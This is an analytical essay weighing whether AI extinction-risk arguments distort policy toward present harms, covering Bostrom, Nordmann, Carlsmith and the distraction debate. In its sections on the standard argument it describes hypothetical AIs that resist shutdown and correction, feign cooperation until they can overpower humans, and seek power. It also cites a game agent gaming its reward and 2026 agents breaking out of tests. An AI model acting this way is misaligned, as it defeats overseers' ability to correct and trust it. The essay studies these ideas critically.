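# Does reasoning about AI extinction risk distort how AI is handled today?

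## What existential-risk reasoning is and what its critics object to

Existential-risk reasoning about artificial intelligence (AI) uses scenarios of future, far more capable systems to work out how they could cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, and what people should do about it beforehand. Its critics say that it distorts how governments and companies handle the AI that already exists. They point to present harms, those that deployed systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and the exploitation of the workers who prepare training data.

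In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and believers use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential risk" for extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. His definition is more useful, because under the narrower one a world where people survive under the permanent control of machines would count as safe.

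Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) dates the public quarrel to the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their "giant AI experiments". In May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that summer. *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told a meeting at RightsCon, a digital-rights conference, that the people raising the alarm were often the ones who had put money into AI companies. Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligent machine would have reason to preserve humans because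 it would depend on them for electricity and chips.

By early 2025 policymakers had largely turned from AI extinction risk to other issues. The subject returned to the front pages in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the risk. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that this figure was "not unreasonable". An essay in *Prospect* complained that hardly anyone had asked where such claims come from.

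### The standard argument

Existential-risk reasoning about AI is older than any of the companies involved. It begins with the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not intend the argument as a warning against building one.

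The usual term today is superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The argument does not strictly need an intelligence explosion to produce one. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, relies on only two premises about capability: that such a machine is possible and that it is achievable fairly soon. He supports the first by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, and that it would be bizarre if this search had found the best possible mind. He acknowledges that the second is harder to argue for.

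The next claim is that the system's goals will not be the ones its makers intended. People are bad at stating exactly what they want, as King Midas was. Small cases already exist. Brookings describes an agent that developers trained on a racing game by rewarding it for points; it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that even a much more intelligent system, which could understand what people really meant, would not necessarily have that as its goal. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. (By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.) As Bostrom noted, the thesis leaves open how likely any particular goal is.

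The third step explains why an odd goal would be dangerous. Suppose a system's only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It will calculate more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has reasons to prevent changes to its goal, become better at reasoning, improve its technology, and acquire more computers, energy and raw material. Almost any other final goal would give a system the same five reasons. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drives", which an earlier writer had used for the same idea, because the argument doesn't require the system to have urges. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble, without having any drive to file them.

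Even giving the system a modest goal may not help. Suppose the goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once the system has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the system has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing it values by checking and no other action serves the goal better.

In the last step, humans lose control of the system. When people notice that something is wrong and try to shut it down or correct it, it has reason to resist. If it is also far better than they are at planning and persuasion, they fail. It may have behaved well until then because cooperation served its goal. In Bostrom's example, a system whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi stops cooperating when it expects to calculate more of them by destroying humanity than by working with it.

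Philosophers who take instrumental convergence seriously disagree about how strong a conclusion it supports. In 2012 Bostrom claimed to have found "a danger", and added that rivalry between several powerful systems might change the picture in ways nobody yet understood. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he held that existential catastrophe was the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. A critic can reject this stronger claim without rejecting the earlier one. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to test whether instrumental convergence supports the stronger claim.

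A second, more ordinary route to disaster is for a person to use AI to make a weapon, such as a new pathogen. This requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with strange goals, and most of the criticism does not address it.

### Hypothetical and counterfactual

Critics often call scenarios of this kind "counterfactual", but "hypothetical" is a better word for a supposition that may or may not come true. Strictly, a counterfactual supposes something the speaker knows to be false, such as that nobody ever colonised the Americas. Philosophers often use the term more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The speaker may be arguing that Jones did take arsenic. In the debate over AI, people use the word even more loosely, for anything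 that does not yet exist or has not yet happened.

One of Good's own predictions began as an open supposition and has since become a counterfactual. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes his judgment that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The outcome was still unknown when Good wrote this, so it made sense to give it a probability, and a colleague who disagreed could have taken a bet. The century ended without such a machine. Asking what would have happened if one had arrived by 2000 is now a counterfactual question in the strict sense, and there is nothing left to bet on. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, made his own forecast that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The second half of that forecast is still open.

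The difference matters because a risk estimate has two parts. Write S for "someone builds a superintelligent system in the next thirty years" and C for "that system causes an existential catastrophe". Then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S),

where the last term is the probability of the catastrophe given that the system exists. If S is known to be false, P(S) is zero and so is the product, however frightening the story that follows from S. If S is open, both factors can lie anywhere between zero and one. Someone who gives S a probability of one half, and the catastrophe a probability of one fifth if S comes true, is committed to one tenth overall. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The philosopher Frank Ramsey had made the underlying point about conditionals, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* reproduces. Two people arguing over "if p, then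 q" are fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. For someone certain that p is false, the only question left is what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. Probabilities of a sort may survive even there: the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that P(C | S) can be well defined when P(S) is zero. But no amount of it adds up to a risk.

Critics cannot fairly reject a scenario just because it has not happened, since next winter's flood has not happened either. They can fairly object that a scenario can have a probability without anyone having good grounds for a particular estimate. Nobody forecasting superintelligence has past cases to work from, as flood forecasters do. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests matter to the dispute because they are at least some kind of evidence.

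People who work on AI risk often use the phrase "counterfactual impact", which means the difference between what happened after an action and what would have happened without it. In the encyclopedia's example, Suzy's stone broke the window because the window would have stayed whole if she had not thrown it. A safety researcher who takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled has little counterfactual impact. This sense of "counterfactual" has no bearing on whether superintelligence is a fantasy.

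### Three charges

Critics of existential-risk reasoning tend to raise several objections at once. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in one sentence of the *Prospect* essay that regulation built around "a future fantasy" loses sight of where the real power lies. He is making two claims, one about the evidence for the scenario and one about its effect on policy. Critics make three charges in all, and each needs its own evidence.

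One objection is that the reasoning is **ungrounded**. Meredith Whittaker has called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects that arguments of this type start with a mere possibility and end by treating it as a fact. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize the standard argument for using "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the system that escapes human control has general intelligence, like a person's but greater, while the system that can have any goal has only instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal somebody has given it. A generally intelligent system could think about its goals and drop the stupid ones, as people sometimes do, but a purely instrumental one may be like a chess program that is unbeatable at chess and has no knowledge of anything else.

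Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, because a system could understand that humans think killing is wrong without sharing that value. His argument seems stronger. Even if a superintelligent system did revise its goals on reflection, Müller and Cannon would still have to show that the new goals would tend to be good for people.

Another charge is that talk of extinction is a **distraction** that takes attention and money away from present harms. This is a claim about newspapers, legislatures and research budgets, and its truth does not depend on whether superintelligence is coming. A July 2025 Brookings commentary makes almost no other charge. It accepts that building superintelligence without solving the problem of its goals would be extremely risky, but still wants policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It based this ranking partly on the claim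 that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of a human technician. That claim is now badly out of date, which weakens the ranking. The position is still coherent, since a real danger can take up too large a share of a limited budget.

The last is **misdirection**, that the reasoning leads the people who build AI to build and test the wrong things. Swoboda and colleagues mention that someone worried about present harms might try to remove bias and abuse from the training data, work that would be ineffective on some accounts of existential risk. On a larger scale, a company that believes superintelligence will settle humanity's future may decide that the safest course is to get there first, and Good himself concluded that people should hurry.

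Any one of these charges could be true without the others. If the scenarios are baseless but only a few philosophers read about them, the reasoning is ungrounded but does no harm. If the danger is real and engineers respond sensibly, but legislators neglect fraud and discrimination to deal with it, only the distraction charge holds. If the danger is real and today's harms get all the attention they deserve, but fear of a careless rival makes every company race, only the misdirection charge holds.

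None of these objections shows that the risk is small. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and if nobody has good grounds for a probability, nobody has good grounds for a low one. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument but add that badly designed or badly used AI could still do very significant damage without any superintelligence. To lower the estimate, a critic has to argue that one of the steps is false or unlikely, as some do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. But that is a positive claim about future machines, and it needs support as much as Bostrom's claims do.

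The distraction charge concerns the effects of talking about the risk, not how large the risk is. Häggström argues that if the danger is a ghost story, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if it is real, silencing the people who study it would be a serious mistake. The demand that people stop talking about the risk therefore relies on the first charge as well as the distraction charge, and it needs a stronger claim than that the risk is "ungrounded". As for misdirection, if fear of extinction is making companies build less safely, it is increasing the risk.

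## The charge that an imagined future is treated as fact

The most careful version of the charge that existential-risk reasoning is ungrounded comes from *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), which barely mentions AI. The paper is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Ethicists at the time were arguing about whether people should use it to read thoughts, sharpen their minds or live forever. Nordmann thought the enthusiasts and their opponents had both started by believing in a future that nobody had given them good reason to believe in.

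### How the "if" drops out

Nordmann criticizes a type of argument he calls the if-and-then. The speaker starts with something that might be possible and goes on to a consequence that people must deal with now. The speaker presents the technology as a guess in the first half of the sentence but treats it as on its way in the second, so the only question left is what to do about it. One example is that if machines come to act more and more on their own, people need to rewrite the criminal law to hold the machines responsible. Another is that if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, people need to prepare for an economy of worldwide abundance.

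Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. He accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. That is true, and it commits nobody to anything until the treatment exists. He objects to the shortened version, that anyone who doubts research can deliver immortality reasonably soon is complicit in murder. This version drops the condition and turns a question about what people would owe each other into an accusation against sceptics. It also creates a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed. Nordmann quotes nobody who says quite this. The closest is the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing a death with medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

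Nordmann doesn't object to every if-then claim about a bad future. In a footnote he considers the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. People responded by asking whether the trends would continue and whether anything could stop them, not by working out an ethics for a submerged country. Both questions concern the past and the present, and their answers determine whether the "if" comes true. He adds that people worried about the climate did not have to assume any new capabilities or scientific breakthroughs.

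Reasoning about AI extinction risk is partly comparable to reasoning about climate change. Many people who worry about AI extinction ask the same questions, namely whether the "if" will come true and whether anyone can prevent it. But they have to assume capabilities that no system has yet shown, and they have nothing comparable to a physical model of the atmosphere.

Much of the paper is about how writers drop the "if" from claims about the future. Sometimes they do it by extrapolating a trend. Nordmann found an example in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. According to the minutes, patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, four years later, and at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. This projection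 rested on only two measurements, which almost any curve could fit. Nordmann replied that spelling by concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend.

Writers can also shift the burden of proof, and Nordmann's example is Bostrom on AI. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that to assume human-level AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is "at least as unwarranted" as the opposite assumption. Nordmann took him to be arguing that because nobody can be certain, both outcomes are equally likely. He compared this to creationists who demand equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is too harsh, because Bostrom concluded only that it is important to consider the possibility, and so still treated human-level AI as hypothetical. But Nordmann is right that "nobody can rule it out" is a very weak reason to pay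 attention to something, because so many things can't be ruled out.

### Credulity, scarce attention and unintelligible questions

Nordmann objects that such arguments rely on credulity, waste ethical concern, and raise questions that nobody can make sense of.

Critics call writers credulous for treating what the laws of physics allow as something people can build. Physics allows an enormous range of things, most of which will never exist.

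Ethical concern is scarce because ethicists have limited time and the public has limited patience. While ethicists discussed machines that would read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which an implant can relieve tremors or severe depression as soon as it is switched on. It can also alter a patient's mood, and Nordmann thought this needed the attention more. The editors of a book on nanoethics defended remote scenarios as disruptive enough to deserve consideration, and suggested that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being caught unprepared. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) answered that this ignores what else people could have done with the same time. They also complained that hardly anyone has an incentive to check bold claims about a technology, or to hold people to account for making them. Researchers can measure whether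 extinction talk really takes attention from present harms.

The complaint about unintelligible questions is the most philosophical and applies least well to AI. Nordmann argues that people cannot judge whether enhanced humans would be better than they are, because they have no standpoint outside themselves. He asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start fighting. But people can see that everyone's death would be bad without imagining being a different kind of creature. The complaint is stronger against the wider definition of existential risk, which requires someone to say what humanity's prospects were and which futures would fall short of them.

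Nordmann accepts philosophers using far-fetched scenarios, such as Descartes's deceiving demon, as long as they learn from the scenarios without believing them. He also wants critics to question any vision that supports research already in progress. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. By Nordmann's test, a company's plan to build such systems is open to criticism today. He would have critics ask why anyone should accept the plan, rather than what life will be like once it has succeeded.

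### The charge applied to AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) use Nordmann's idea in a review of the academic literature on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of scholarly publications, and found 233 items. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, 81 remained. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to identify the assumptions it relied on.

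Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. The papers typically described AI as an independent agent that keeps getting more capable. Many defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and some treated machine consciousness as a matter of time. Dates and probabilities were very common. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise.

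The finding about chips and investment is the most damaging because these present conditions decide whether the "if" comes true, and Nordmann's point about the Netherlands was that people should examine such conditions first. One exception in the sample is the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating pace. He argues that research is producing less for the same effort, and that Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip, is coming to an end. He may be wrong about how much these limits will hold AI back, but he identifies a particular step and gives reasons to think it unlikely.

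The finding about consciousness weakens the case for extinction risk less than it seems to, because the standard argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. A system that calculates the decimals of pi has a reason to avoid being switched off whether or not it feels anything. Authors who rely on consciousness are defending a weaker argument than Bostrom's.

In their review, Bareis and colleagues describe their findings with words like "many" and "almost no", so a reader cannot tell whether a fault appears in 20 papers or 60. They also left out books and reports, which contain much of the case for AI risk, and they admit that their databases miss some views. Their conclusion also goes further than their evidence. They say nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are, but poor arguments for a scenario don't make it implausible.

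Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that belief in AI extinction risk rests on three fallacies. The first is that intelligence is one general thing that a machine could have more of than humans do. The second is that machines would develop wants of their own, including a wish to survive. The third is that a machine that is better at calculating would gain almost unlimited power over physical resources and institutions.

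Mueller's complaint is different from Nordmann's, because someone can state the "if" clearly and still rely on a false premise. His point about wants does not apply to Bostrom, who avoided the word "drives" for this reason. The point about power is harder to answer. A system that out-thinks everybody would still need money, factories and laboratories. It would have to get them by persuasion, theft or permission, and the standard argument includes little about how long that would take or how often it would fail.

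In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accuses Bostrom of something closer to the error Nordmann describes. He says Bostrom treats the possibility of superintelligence as obvious and never explains how it would come about. This is unfair to *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter on possible routes. Grba also sees no reason to think that software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom doesn't think so either, since in his argument domination is only a means to the software's goal.

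### Roache's reply, and Grunwald's compromise

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She focused on his claim that speculation wastes ethical concern, because she did not find his other complaints compelling on their own. She doubted that the supposedly unintelligible questions were unintelligible.

Roache argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, science would go ahead without ethical guidance, and ethicists would have to give up some of their most important projects. She added that likelihood alone can't settle how much attention a scenario deserves, because a sufficiently bad outcome is worth preparing for even if it is very improbable. She made this point against two ethicists who wanted to take precautions only against "credible" threats. Their rule was supposed to be more cautious than ordinary cost–benefit analysis, but it would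 miss some dangers that cost–benefit analysis catches. She also noted that people's sense of how likely something is depends partly on whether they like it and on how familiar and controllable it seems, so those biases would affect what gets discussed under a rule of discussing only likely things. She concluded that the issue of speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable.

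This is a good answer to anyone who says that ethicists should stop speculating. It is a weaker answer to Nordmann and Rip, whose point about opportunity costs is already a cost–benefit argument, and one they think favours present problems. Roache's rule also has trouble with life extension. Abolishing death by ageing would be worth so much that even a tiny chance of success could outweigh nearly everything else, so someone who demands support for the research "however unlikely" success is can claim to be following her advice. To rebut that claim, a critic needs a well-grounded estimate of how unlikely success is.

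The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald suggested a compromise. The ethics of a new technology depends on assumptions about the future, so he wants people to examine how well founded those assumptions are before drawing conclusions from them. Where the assumptions are too weak to support advice, philosophers can still explore what the technology would mean. He proposed calling this work "explorative philosophy" and keeping it separate from applied ethics. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, says that Nordmann thinks of anticipation too narrowly, as preparing for something based on knowledge of what may come. People also use scenarios to explore alternatives, or to examine critically what other people's visions take for granted.

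For AI, this compromise would preserve the use of imagined futures in philosophy but not in politics. Bostrom's example of a system that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips works well as exploration. But asking governments to stop companies from training large AI models requires some claim about how likely the danger is. That is true even under the philosopher Seth Lazar's looser limit, the "technological horizon", which includes any future that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions.

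### A probability for each step

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to supply that claim. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the argument into six steps, all about the period before 2070. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had come true.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
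| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Making systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
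| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is P(S) × P(C | S) with more factors:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith never treats a possibility as a fact. Someone who doubts that companies would have much reason to deploy such systems can change 80% to 20%, and the overall estimate falls to about 1.3%. Doubting a step doesn't make anyone complicit. In 2022 Carlsmith reported that his own estimate had risen to more than 10%.

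A critic can still ask where the numbers come from. For the first step, Carlsmith could draw on other people's forecasts. Bareis and colleagues mention one survey, popular in their sample, in which experts on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. They add that experts' dates vary so much that people question whether the forecasts are useful. The later steps rest on judgement, without a comparable tradition of surveys. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish a 40% chance of humanity losing power from a 50% one, yet differences of that size change the result considerably. If Carlsmith had made each of the first five probabilities ten percentage points lower, his answer would have been about 2%, while raising them by the same amount would have made it 12%.

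The format may also push the answer down. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so the more steps they multiply, the lower the result tends to be. Carlsmith was also estimating only one route to catastrophe, and a total would have to include the others.

Bareis and colleagues object more broadly to putting numbers on extinction. They think a percentage makes its author look like an expert who can calculate the future, whereas a description in words would show how uncertain the matter is. A percentage can also pressure people to act, because those who are told that a measure would cut the risk by a certain amount will feel that they ought to take it. The predictions in their own sample are too far apart to be measurements. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini,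 according to Bareis and colleagues, speculate that one type of AI system could bring the chance of catastrophe down to about 0.05%.

But leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the guesswork. Two people can agree that a risk is "serious" while one means one in three and the other means one in a thousand. A government that spends nothing on the problem has also made a judgement, which is harder to criticise because nobody wrote it down. Carlsmith's table is most useful for finding the row where two people disagree. Quoting the 5% as though somebody had measured it is the misuse that Bareis and colleagues worry about.

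### Which arguments lose the "if"

Some writing about AI does commit Nordmann's error, such as work that treats machine consciousness as only a matter of time. Lavazza and Vilaça, whose paper is in the sample, come close when they respond to the possible extinction of *Homo sapiens* by suggesting that it might be worth starting to think about humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs". This is very similar to working out an ethics for the submerged Netherlands.

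The careful versions of the standard argument don't treat an imagined future as fact. When Bostrom called catastrophe the "default outcome", he meant the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine, which leaves open whether anyone will create one. That condition is easily lost when other people repeat the claim. A reader who remembers only that extinction is the default outcome mistakes a conditional claim for a prediction, and Bostrom's critics can make this mistake as easily as his admirers.

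An argument can also acknowledge that extinction is uncertain without that uncertainty affecting its conclusion. Longtermists give great moral weight to all the people who might live in the future. If a trillion future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction still amounts to a million expected deaths, and a higher estimate of future lives makes that number larger. Almost any probability would therefore lead to the same conclusion, just as it did for the person who wanted to abolish ageing.

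One way to catch someone treating an imagined future as fact is to ask whether their advice would change if the risk were a hundred times smaller. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 0.05% chance to four million. Four million is still a great many, but anyone who wants to put extinction risk first would then have to compare it with other things that kill millions of people.

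## The charge that extinction talk serves AI companies and crowds out present harms

Many people who make the distraction argument add that AI companies gain when attention moves away from present harms, and a few suspect the companies intend it.

Timnit Gebru and three co-authors made an early version of this charge on 31 March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause in training new models. Writing for DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, they complained that the letter ignored present harms: companies exploiting workers and taking huge amounts of data, a surge of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was slightly unfair, because the letter also recommended watermarks, which help people tell synthetic media from real, and they praised it for that. But a pause would have done little about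 their other examples, such as workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what AI systems produce.

They also objected to how people talk about AI. When people describe a program as a mind with plans of its own, they begin to blame the program for the damage and forget the company that built and sold it. Gebru told The Markup that calling the models intelligent allows companies to "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". The warning about loose language is fair, but people who fear extinction often blame the companies too. Jacob Coxon, whom Kinzinger quotes in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, complained when he left Anthropic that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

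The June 2023 editorial in *Nature* ended by declaring that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors gave two main reasons. Talk of an all-powerful technology encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. Such talk also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what the rules should be.

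### Limited attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, make the argument without accusing anyone of bad faith. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and money is limited, so making AI extinction a "global priority", as the 2023 statement asked, means giving lower priority to something else, such as privacy, biased decision-making systems or climate change. They point out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet people spend relatively little on preventing that because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing. They don't want research on AI extinction risk to stop, and they think some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, would be useful straight away.

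They add that rules designed for one danger can hinder work on another. Restricting the open release of models and their training data makes sense if the aim is to stop an AI system from escaping human control, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to examine AI systems or for regulators to prevent monopolies. This is a better objection than the general point that attention is scarce, because a bigger budget wouldn't resolve the conflict.

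Whether the diversion is a mistake depends partly on whether work on extinction risk can safely wait. Richards and colleagues think it can, because AI could not do without people until somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the building of data centres. They expect that to take a long time and to give people plenty of chances to step in. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this underrates a superintelligent system, which might get what it needs by manipulating people. Safeguards may also take a long time to develop. If they take twenty years and the warning signs appear only five years before the danger, safeguards begun when the signs appear will be ready fifteen years too late.

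### How companies could gain

Critics describe several ways in which a company could benefit from frightening people about its own product.

One argument is that talk of danger makes the product look powerful. In *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Gebru mocked the idea that artificial general intelligence will be a god if you build it the right way and the devil if you build it the wrong way. Either way, the builder has made something immensely powerful. Kinzinger, a former US congressman, argues that Sam Altman's predictions told "every investor on earth that they cannot afford to miss this". But those predictions were mostly about AI replacing human work, which is a much better sales pitch than extinction, because an investor who really expected everyone to die would gain nothing from the returns. Saying that the technology is dangerous but this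 company can handle it would help sales, and The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* describes Anthropic's position that way.

Executives could also gain authority over the rules. If the danger lies in systems that only a few companies understand, governments will have to ask those companies what to do. People who know AI through its effects on them then have less to contribute. Myers West and Kak, in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, complain that much of the discussion is far removed from how people use AI today. Gebru and her co-authors wanted artists, gig workers and immigrants facing automated border controls to have a say.

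A third advantage is that nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. An Undark essay on why AI's creators are the ones raising the alarm suggested that warning about a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with immediate harms. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Patients had also sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly denied them care their doctors had recommended.

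The lawsuits show that years of extinction talk have not kept present harms out of court. A judge deciding a wrongful-death claim has to consider what the product did to the person who died. If extinction talk protects companies, it is more likely to do so by distracting legislators, who could make such cases easier to win. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that under current law courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Legislators would probably have to pass a law to impose strict liability, and they might not do so if they spent their time on superintelligence.

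### Motive and effect

The distraction charge is about effects. A critic who also alleges a bad motive needs evidence about what executives believe and what they are trying to achieve. The sincerity of a warning doesn't determine whether it crowds out other subjects.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, argues that extinction talk serves AI companies and crowds out present harms. He writes that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a new method, which is to talk about harms that have not happened yet. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination and deepfakes.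 Elon Musk and others then called for a moratorium, which none of the executives among them observed. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules drawn up by American companies. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

This order of events shows that the extinction statement reached a very powerful politician. It doesn't show that the statement made her defend the AI Act less firmly, since she could have had other reasons for holding back, such as a fear that European companies would fall behind. Kayser-Bril accepts that a secret agreement among executives is unlikely. He thinks they probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it. His colleagues Müller and Spielkamp are milder in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously, but think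 that extreme hope and extreme fear both leave out the question of who is responsible.

Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. He means this to show how unusual the AI companies are, but it also gives a reason to doubt that scaring the public is good for business, since tobacco and nuclear companies never tried it. He could answer that AI is a special case, because a system capable of overpowering humanity would presumably also be very good at writing software, whereas making a cigarette deadlier doesn't make it better for smokers in any other way.

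A bigger problem for the motive claim is that industry figures have argued on the other side, which suggests that extinction talk was not a strategy the industry shared. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the Noema essay with Richards, is a vice president at Google. Swoboda and colleagues also mention Nick Clegg, then at Meta, and Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, who both wanted people to concentrate on nearer problems.

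Critics have also changed their minds about what the companies want. In 2023 they usually said that extinction talk helped companies avoid regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and for new government rules, and Kinzinger found it suspicious that Altman and Musk agreed within a day. The investor Michael Burry called the warnings "hype and puffery" and asked why such companies would suddenly want regulation (Goble, 2026, *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*). Both accusations can be true, because a company might oppose liability for present harms and support licences that keep rivals out. But critics have to say which laws they think a company wants. If they treat both support for regulation and opposition to it as proof of bad faith, nothing the company does could count against their accusation.

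### The argument set out in premises

Swoboda and colleagues restated the distraction argument so that readers could check each step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, listed in the left-hand column below. Its second premise is that talk with those effects distracts people from the harms AI causes today. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

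| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, investment has risen sharply | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; money could go to both kinds of problem |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent, but many others take part | Their existing wealth and power explain it better | It could |
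| AI companies steer public debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate legislation on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

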